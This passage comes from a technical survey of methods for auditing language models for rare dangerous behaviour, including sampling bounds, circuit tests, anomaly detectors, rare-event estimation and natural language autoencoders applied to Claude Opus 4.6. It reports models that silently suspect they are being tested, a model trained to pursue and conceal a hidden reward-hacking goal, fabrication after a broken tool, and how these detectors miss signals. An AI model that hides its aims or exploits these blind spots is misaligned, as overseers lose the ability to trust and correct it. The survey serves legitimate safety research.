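With *p* = 0.001, the chance is about 9.5% for 100 prompts, and it reaches 95% at ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 prompts. At two hours a graph, that is 6,000 hours of reading. (Drawing from the fixed set of 10,000 without repeats would take about 2,600 prompts.)

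The same formula gives an upper bound on *p* when an auditor finds no cases in *n* prompts. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the left side is close to *e*^(−*np*), so *np* is about ln 20, or about 3. The upper bound is therefore about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean prompts, the pathway could still act on one prompt in 1,000, or 1,000 times a day in a model that answers a million prompts a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that at this volume even a one-in-a-million chance of harm produces one harmful output a day on average. An auditor would need three million clean prompts to bound the rate at one in a million by sampling.

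The bound applies only to prompts like those in the sample. If a pathway responds to a phrase in Portuguese contracts and the sample is all in English, *p* is 0 in the sample, and checking more English prompts gives no information about the contracts. An attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every prompt. The bound also assumes that the reader would recognize the pathway if they saw it.

Sampling real traffic reduces the mismatch. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes the openings of real conversations and has the new model continue them. This was better than a set of deliberately challenging prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common after release, and it gave better estimates of the rate in six of nine categories of disallowed content. But assuming that the previous rate would continue worked about as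 well. The simulation did better than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. The previous rate does not help, however, with a pathway that only the new model has.

### Where a published circuit fails

An auditor who cannot read 3,000 explanations can ask a program to put them in a useful order. One option is to rank prompts by how badly the summary fails on them. This is the test that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, applied to three circuits that other researchers had published:

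- **The gift task.** The model is again GPT-2 Small.
- **Greater-than.** GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where any number above 94 is valid.
- **Docstring.** A four-layer model made only of attention heads has to name the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

They measured the gap between circuit and model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *M*(*t*) is the probability that the full model gives to token *t*, and *C*(*t*) is the circuit's, the divergence is

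*D* = Σ *M*(*t*) ln(*M*(*t*) / *C*(*t*)).

Suppose the model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%. A circuit that gives the same probabilities has a divergence of 0, one that gives each name 50% has a divergence of 0.37, and one that gives "Mary" 1% and "John" 99% has a divergence of 3.8.

The researchers disabled the connections outside a circuit by replacing their activity with activity from a second prompt of the same type. They tested a million pairs of prompts for each task in two ways. In the stricter version, any prompt could supply the replacement activity. In the other, they matched the pairs as the original studies had, so in the gift task, for example, both prompts mentioned the same object and place.

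| Task | Pairs | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift task | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Gift task | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The matched results for the gift task are the clearest example of an average hiding large errors. The circuit usually stays close to the model, but its worst divergence is 15 times the mean. In one of the worst prompts, Stephen and Jacob are at a house, and the text ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model predicts "Stephen", while the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". With unrestricted pairs, the circuit does poorly even on average, so the mean is enough to reveal a problem.

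The greater-than circuit performed well. In its worst matched case, the divergence was only 0.60, although this was more than eight standard deviations above the mean. For a period beginning in 1520, the model's top answer was 1530 and the circuit's was 1521, both valid. An auditor who ranked prompts by standard deviations alone would spend time on differences like this.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso read the ten worst matched pairs from the gift task and found that eight involved a kiss, a necklace or a ring. These are three of the eight objects in the dataset, so chance would give about four. They hypothesize that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But all ten prompts used the wording "had a lot of fun at", which could be part of the cause, and they did not identify the components responsible.

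For docstring, seven of the ten worst unrestricted pairs drew their replacement activity from the same prompt. That prompt has a parameter called "file", and the circuit predicted "file" in all seven cases. This suggests that something outside the circuit matters, but it also shows that the test itself can create outliers. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* similarly found that changing the ablation changed how often, and how badly, faithfulness favoured the worse of two circuits. An auditor should therefore check whether a prompt still ranks near the top with different replacement prompts.

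The researchers also worked out how many samples it takes to bound a high percentile of the divergence. The simplest bound is the largest value in the sample. It is at least as high as the true 99.9th percentile if any sample comes from the top 0.1%, and about 3,000 independent samples give a 95% chance of that, as in the opening example. A tighter bound uses a slightly lower value from the sample and needs more data. They would need 31,236 samples to bound the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence. Neither bound limits how large the divergence can be on the worst prompt.

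*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites the test when warning that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs. It also notes that many researchers keep every outgoing connection from a circuit's components, which lets the components use connections that the discovery method never identified and can make the circuit look better than it is. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso avoided this by keeping only the circuit's own connections.

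*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that agreement on a single input is very weak evidence that the circuit and the model use the same algorithm. A poor circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence, and adding correct edges can then move its output further from the model's. A large divergence is therefore a good reason to read a prompt, but a prompt with a small divergence may still need reading.

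*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes beyond sampling by looking for circuits whose output provably stays within a set distance of the model's throughout a continuous region around known inputs. This rules out failures from small changes to those inputs, but not failures on different kinds of prompts.

In the opening example, the averaged circuit lacks the dangerous edge. If that pathway changes the model's answer, the ten prompts should rank near the top by divergence. But the divergence, like ExplainReduce's loss, compares only outputs, so it can miss a pathway that doesn't change them.

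### Activity unlike a trusted set

Looking at a model's internal activity might catch a rare pathway even when it leads to the usual answer. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, gives the example of an AI system that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. The system may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The two predictions look identical, but the system should reach them in different ways.

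Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from a trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, and flags new inputs whose internal activity looks different. An early version, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), summarizes each input as a list of numbers *x* read from the model's layers. It computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these lists over the trusted set, then scores each new input by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

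*d* = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)).

Mahalanobis distance accounts for which measurements normally rise and fall together. Suppose two measurements each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean on an ordinary graph, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second point is much more suspicious because the two measurements rarely move in opposite directions.

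Researchers tested such detectors on "quirky" models trained to answer accurately when a prompt mentioned Alice and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. The detector is fitted only to Alice examples and then has to flag Bob examples. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random Bob example a higher score than a random Alice example. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for a simple detector, and nearly 0.99 on datasets where the model had learned the quirk strongly.

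Later results were less encouraging. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that new detectors based on attribution scores did not consistently beat ones that used only the model's activity. So far, there is little evidence that explaining each input improves detection. The team got better results by scoring whole batches of inputs. That helps if a batch is full of anomalies, but ten unusual prompts among 10,000 would barely change a batch's statistics.

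Detection also depended on the model. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* found much worse performance on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral 7B for tasks other than arithmetic, although both models had the same training. Llama still showed the quirk, but its internal states for Alice and Bob were closer together. An auditor who gets no alarms therefore cannot tell whether the model lacks an anomalous pathway or has one that resembles normal activity. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried a wider range of measurements, including how the model responds to changes in its activity, and again got good results on only some tasks.

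*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares inputs by the weights they depend on. It uses influence functions, which estimate how strongly two examples are linked through the model's weights, to find outputs with no such link to the trusted set. The method resembles the gradient clusters, except that an input is interesting when it matches nothing in the trusted set.

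All these detectors need a trusted set of prompts on which the dangerous pathway does not act, because they treat any pathway that acts on those prompts as normal. The set must also be broad. If it contains no poetry, for example, the detector may flag every poem.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Other researchers estimate how often a specific bad output will occur, even if it is too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods against known frequencies. They used three small language models and eight artificial kinds of input, such as random Spanish tokens. For each kind, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) and recorded how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then chose 256 tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one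 in a billion, and allowed each method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. Ordinary sampling would almost never find a case in so few runs.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Each input *x* gets the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is its original probability and *q*(*x*) its new one. Suppose a trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000, and the auditor makes it appear in one in 100. A sample of 1,000 prompts should contain ten cases, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimated rate is 10 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the original rate.

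The alternative, activation extrapolation, works without finding any case. Wu and Hilton's best version splits the model's final activity on each input into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part, treating the parts as independent. This turns 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The method then counts how many of these would produce the target token.

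Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. It also suits an audit better, because it finds prompts that trigger the output, and the auditor can then trace those prompts. But it fails if the search finds no trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible even though the probability of that output is easy to estimate.

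This weakness mattered on Wu and Hilton's own benchmark. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the importance-sampling methods often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all estimates, including the zeros, with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

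Parulekar and Liu's own method uses splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, such as turning a one-in-a-million event into six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The method starts with typical internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates variations on them and repeats. Its estimates were less biased than those of activation extrapolation but varied more from token to token. Which method did better depended on how errors were weighted. Activation extrapolation did better when underestimates counted much more than overestimates, because its own estimates tended to be too high. An auditor worried about a catastrophic output might accept that bias and the additional false alarms.

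In these experiments, each input had one fixed output, but chatbot answers are usually partly random. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each. When Llama 3.1 8B always used the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. An audit based on per-input explanations may therefore miss the pathway behind an occasional harmful answer if it explains only the usual refusal.

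To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues steered a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sampled from the copy and corrected the probabilities by importance sampling. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the worst of 25 paraphrases, none of them designed as an attack.

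In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a steered copy. They use the model's internal activity to judge which partial answers seem to be heading towards the rare outcome, and use more of the sampling budget to continue those. On safety-related tasks, this was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

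### Extrapolating from the worst of a sample

A sample with no failures may still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score

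ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls linearly as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts has a score of −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.06%, and the line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 100,000 prompts in use should then score −1, or 6.6%, and the worst of ten million should score 0, or 37%.

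The team tested the method on automatically written requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. Most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, because that takes little compute to calculate. The team did not test what happens when the deployment prompts differ from the evaluation prompts.

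In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a serious forecasting failure on real prompts. They took toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models.

This can happen when the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of prompt, because the line then describes only the common kinds. In another of their experiments, users tried to extract a password from a model, and specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, so the forecast was usually based only on the weaker ones.

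Extrapolating from scores on other prompts works when a risk grows gradually from prompt to prompt, but not when a separate mechanism switches on. If a dangerous pathway is completely inactive on 999 prompts out of 1,000, the scores on those prompts provide no information about it. Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the worst case on unseen prompts, but they randomly split paraphrases of the same 309 requests into evaluation and test sets, so the test set contained few new kinds of prompt.

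Schwarzer and Niekum address this problem by retraining the model so that its worst cases are easier to forecast. In the password experiment, retraining cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. They acknowledge that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. To check, they ran a harder version of the experiment and sampled 8,064 longer replies each from the original and retrained 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and the retrained model leaked it in none.

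### False alarms and severity

Any method that flags unusual prompts will also flag harmless ones. In the opening example, suppose a detector catches nine of the ten dangerous prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990. The auditor gets about 100 false alarms and nine real cases, so about 8% of the flags are real. The table shows how that share changes with the false-alarm rate. The first two rows use the false-alarm rates implied by AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.99 if the scores for normal and dangerous prompts follow bell curves of equal width.

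| Normal prompts wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real cases caught | Share of flags that are real | Reading time at two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.8% (AUROC 0.95) | 1,480 | 9 | 0.6% | 2,978 hours |
| 2.2% (AUROC 0.99) | 223 | 9 | 4% | 464 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 8% | 218 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 47% | 38 hours |

A detector that seems very accurate can therefore still produce far more false alarms than real cases, and the imbalance grows as the pathway gets rarer. If the pathway acts on one prompt in 100,000, a million prompts contain about ten real cases, but a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 10,000 harmless prompts.

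Most outliers may be oddities, and reading them may waste time better spent on common behaviour. The circuit tests offer some support for this concern, since the greater-than circuit's worst cases were valid answers. Jones and colleagues similarly argue that searching for bad behaviour with optimized prompts can turn up cases too rare to occur in practice.

An auditor can read the flagged prompts in order of potential harm instead of strangeness, using a language model to rate how much harm each output could do. Suppose the model rates eight of the nine dangerous outputs as severe, along with five of the 100 false alarms. The auditor can start with those 13 explanations and finish them in 26 hours, compared with 218 hours for all 109. Even a fairly crude severity rating helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's.

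Severity ratings miss harm that is not apparent in the output, such as a subtle flaw in a long computer program. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that evade the judge. It would be sensible to reserve some reading time for prompts with very unusual activity but harmless-looking outputs.

Severity can also guide the search. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to models' outputs, without access to their internals. Its method, RareTrap, generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe outputs, creates variations whose outputs are at least as severe, and repeats until some outputs pass a chosen threshold. If it keeps the most severe tenth three times, and 20 of the final 100 prompts pass the threshold, the estimated probability that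 a random prompt would pass is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

Eshra and colleagues measured two kinds of wasteful output, excessive length and endless repetition, which a program can score without a judge. They tested ten open models for both and found the behaviour in every one. They also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessive length and found it in both. As few as 200 runs were enough for an estimate. However, the prompts are token strings that the method assembles from random numbers with the help of another language model, and changing that helper model changed the estimates considerably. The results can show which of two models has the higher risk on the same artificial prompts, but the researchers caution against reading them as rates in real use.

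## Text explanations in bulk: the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Ranking unusual prompts helps an auditor choose which cases to look at, but each circuit can still take hours to read, whereas a paragraph of text takes a minute. A program can also search thousands of paragraphs for a word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a model's internal state in ordinary English. The team at Anthropic had already used NLAs in the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The team also computed rates from the explanations for many transcripts, including how often the model seemed to suspect a test without saying so.

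### Two models and a round trip

An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token after one of its layers. An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of an ordinary word and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. If *h* is the activation, *z* the text and AR(*z*) the rebuilt version, training minimizes the average of

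‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖².

ADAG's simulator similarly grades a description by predicting numbers from it, but here the grade is also used to train the model that writes the descriptions. This training doesn't require correct descriptions as examples, which is useful because nobody knows exactly what an activation encodes.

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE). To calculate it, they divide the NLA's average error by the error from always guessing the mean activation, then subtract the result from 1. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

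Plain copies of the model write nonsense when given an activation, so training began with imitation. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then made the verbalizer more likely to write texts that led to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor continued training on the new texts. A penalty for drifting from the starting style helped keep the writing readable. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

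Two cooperating models could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

An NLA text describes what one activation seems to encode, but it can't show what put the information there or whether later layers used it. In one case from the audit, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph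 then traced the pathway to the answer. A feature for "ends in 91", active before the tool call, outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's output.

### From texts to rates

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves the same way outside them. Some models now say in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and a model might also suspect this without saying so. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so in one transcript and never mentioned a test, but an NLA text read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

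To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a text for each. An automated grader, working from a written prompt, judged whether each text referred to a test or benchmark. If any of the 50 did, the transcript counted as showing awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

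They applied the procedure to seven tests of alignment and nine of capability, and to ordinary use for comparison. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate is below 1% for claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to share for training. Among 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the procedure flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

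The any-of-50 rule makes these rates hard to interpret on their own. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of texts independently, it would flag 78% of transcripts with nothing to find. Its false alarms must be far rarer than that, because the rates in ordinary use are low. The 97% agreement alone could not have shown this. The rule also turns a small share of flagged texts into a much higher rate of flagged transcripts. If flags were spread evenly, only about six flagged texts in 1,000 would produce a rate of 26%.

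The researchers treated the 4% for Claude Code as an approximate noise floor. That figure comes from two cases out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test with a rate just above 5% isn't clearly different from ordinary coding. SWE-bench Verified is clearly different, but some of its flagged texts named the benchmark, and recognizing a well-known set of programming problems is less worrying than suspecting a safety test.

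The rule can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the rate from NLA texts was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly mentioned a test. The open mention took up only a few tokens in responses of thousands, so random sampling could easily miss it. For example, if 20 of 5,000 tokens reflect the suspicion, a random sample of 50 misses all of them about 82% of the time. Sampling was only part of the problem, because even the texts for tokens next to the open mention did not refer to a test.

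### Checking the rates

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect the belief. They compared tests with ordinary use, and they also steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt that mentioned testing and on a matched prompt that did not. On all six tests they tried, steering towards awareness raised the rate and steering away lowered it. This mainly shows that the texts reflect the concept when researchers add it to the model's internal state.

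They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests. For instance, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run an experiment and wanted help reading the results. The rate was the same or lower on all eleven tests, although several differences were within noise.

These checks support comparisons between tests, but the researchers warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, add that a state encoding artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. The checks therefore show that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they don't show that it is a belief about being tested.

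Another finding from the audit had firmer support. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The researchers counted references to languages in the NLA texts for five such transcripts. References to the language of the eventual answer appeared long before the model switched, sometimes before the prompt gave any plausible clue, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The texts led the team to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. The team then found such examples in the data, a check that did not depend on the NLA.

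### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

The team also tested whether NLAs help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this.

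The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the target and use tools. It succeeded if its report showed that the target knew the target's own odd habits exploited known biases of reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned on 22 hand-graded examples.

According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA and no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to show one of its habits, read the NLA texts for the response, and found the habit described as a known reward-model bias.

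This is a real improvement on a hard task, but most investigations still failed. If ten runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time. The auditor would then have to recognize which of the ten reports was right. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. NLAs also gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, because searching for "reward model" led almost directly to the invented study.

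The researchers also used earlier work to choose which layer to examine. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where a previous study had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor of an ordinary model would not know which layer held the incriminating information.

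### False statements and recurring themes

NLA texts contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the texts into claims and check them against the input. For an input about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the input did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. These figures cover only claims about the input. Claims about the model's reasoning could be more or less accurate.

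Training does not remove the false claims, because a false text can still lead to a good reconstruction. The same study tested this by training two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's normal summaries and reached a final FVE of 0.70. The other started from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false and reached 0.68, although a Claude judge found 99.3% of its claims implausible. The share of the normal NLA's claims judged plausible also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%. FVE stayed high probably because both NLAs usually named the final token correctly, and much of the reconstruction depends on that part of the text. An NLA that started from only the closing paragraph of Claude's summaries reached an FVE of 0.67. Similarly, *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* reports that a small penalty on length made texts 28% shorter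 with almost no change in FVE.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and to trust a specific claim more when it recurs at several tokens. In their data, claims about the last token of a passage were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the texts for the nine tokens before it. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

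The advice works badly when the important finding is a single rare case. Suppose an auditor reads 50 texts from each of 200 transcripts, and only one of the 10,000 correctly describes an attempt to mislead a grader. An auditor who required three matching texts would discard it along with the made-up claims.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with a language model as the reader. They took models that other researchers had trained to give bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports, and used an NLA to describe how each model's activations differed from the original's. Nearly every description began with a label for genre and format, such as "blog-style article tone", while only some mentioned the subject of the training. The reader mistook the labels for the main signal and rarely mentioned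 the harmful behaviour in its conclusions. Its reports averaged 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5, better than the 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models but worse than the 3.55 for a method that analyses activation differences without an NLA.

As with circuits, an auditor can instead look for what recurs across several explanations of the same case. The verbalizer's output is partly random, so it can produce several texts about one activation. A thought that occurred at only one token could still recur in those texts.

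### How much an auditor can skip

An NLA for a Claude model writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured what an auditor loses by reading explanations for only some of the tokens. They used the NLAs for four open models to generate 4.7 million explanations, one for every token in four collections of transcripts. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read each explanation on its own and judged, yes or no, whether it described the threat in question.

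The threats included prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes. In one collection, text explanations for the injected words were 13 to 66 times as likely to describe the injection as those for other words. The researchers then trained a simple ranker to order positions using the structure of the conversation, such as who was speaking and where the reply began. The table shows an auditor's success rate from reading only the top 5% of positions, as a share of the success rate from reading all of them.

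| Collection | At least one relevant text | At least three relevant texts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections (OpenPromptInjection) | 99.5% | 78.5% |
| Attempts to hijack a model that guards an access code (Tensor Trust) | 100% | 99.8% |
| Models hiding a secret word | 95.8% | 56.8% |

On a fourth collection, of honest and lying answers, the auditor kept 81% of the success rate with one relevant text. For the hidden words, requiring three texts instead of one reduced the number of successes by about two fifths. The high figures for Tensor Trust mean little, because between 68% and 86% of its texts counted as relevant and choosing texts at random did just as well.

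The method would probably perform worse in audits of long transcripts than it did here. The typical transcripts had between 74 and 264 tokens, far fewer than a long programming session. Torrielli and colleagues also measured only whether a text was about the threat, not whether it was accurate.

### The November 2026 evaluation

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests that resemble an auditor's work and have known answers. They trained their NLAs on Qwen3-8B, another small open model, and used three kinds of task:

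- **Latent knowledge.** The NLA texts should reveal something the model has picked up but cannot reliably report, such as an essay writer's native language. When Qwen read the NLA texts, it usually guessed more accurately than when it read the essays themselves.
- **Hint influence.** Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it gives the wrong answer, a judge has to tell from the NLA text whether the mark caused the error. The researchers know the truth because they also ask the question without the mark.
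- **Fabrication.** Qwen has to look something up with a broken tool and invents a result without admitting it. The NLA texts should show that the model represents the result as invented.

The researchers then changed the NLA to read activations from many layers and a weighted average of those at earlier tokens. The new version beat the original on most of their tests. Reading several layers addresses the problem in the auditing benchmark, where what the texts could reveal depended on the choice of layer. But results did not improve on hint influence, the task closest to asking why a model did something. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit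 to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

For long transcripts, they averaged the activations over a window of *w* tokens so that one text could cover them all. As with attribution scores, averaging dilutes a signal that appears in only one place. Secret words became steadily harder to recover as the window widened, because their signal was concentrated at the start of the model's reply. Training an NLA on windows of up to 256 tokens made this drop in recovery smaller. Fabrications became easier to detect until the window was wider than the invented passage. An auditor could use wide windows to find sustained behaviour in a transcript, but would need single-token texts to find a brief signal.

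To reduce false claims, the researchers added a short final phase of training in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded accurate statements and penalized false ones. Accuracy on checkable claims rose substantially. The only clear drawback was that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the model. But when they applied the reward throughout training, the texts became vague. For example, an ordinary NLA wrongly placed a Korean-language event at named universities, while the NLA rewarded throughout training described an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university, which is less likely to be false but also less useful.

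The judge could compare claims only with the input and its likely continuations. Under its instructions, it neither credited nor penalized claims about the model's inner state, the claims an auditor most needs to trust. Explanations could therefore become more accurate about the input without becoming more accurate about the model's motives.

Longer training did not reliably help either. Every test score improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the texts became worse at indicating when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. This is probably because the verbalizer has limited space and gradually replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation. FVE is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training.

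### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld argue that this mismatch is built into the method. A text might describe an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words identifies the activation, and may be all the reconstructor needs. The claim about softening bad news explains what the activation does. Replacing that claim with a false one would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed activation. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that its explanation is true.

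They also object to the advice to treat NLA texts as hypotheses. The advice works for ordinary behaviour, which auditors can test in other ways. But there may be no independent test for hidden aims or strategic deception in a real model, in which case the auditor has only the text.

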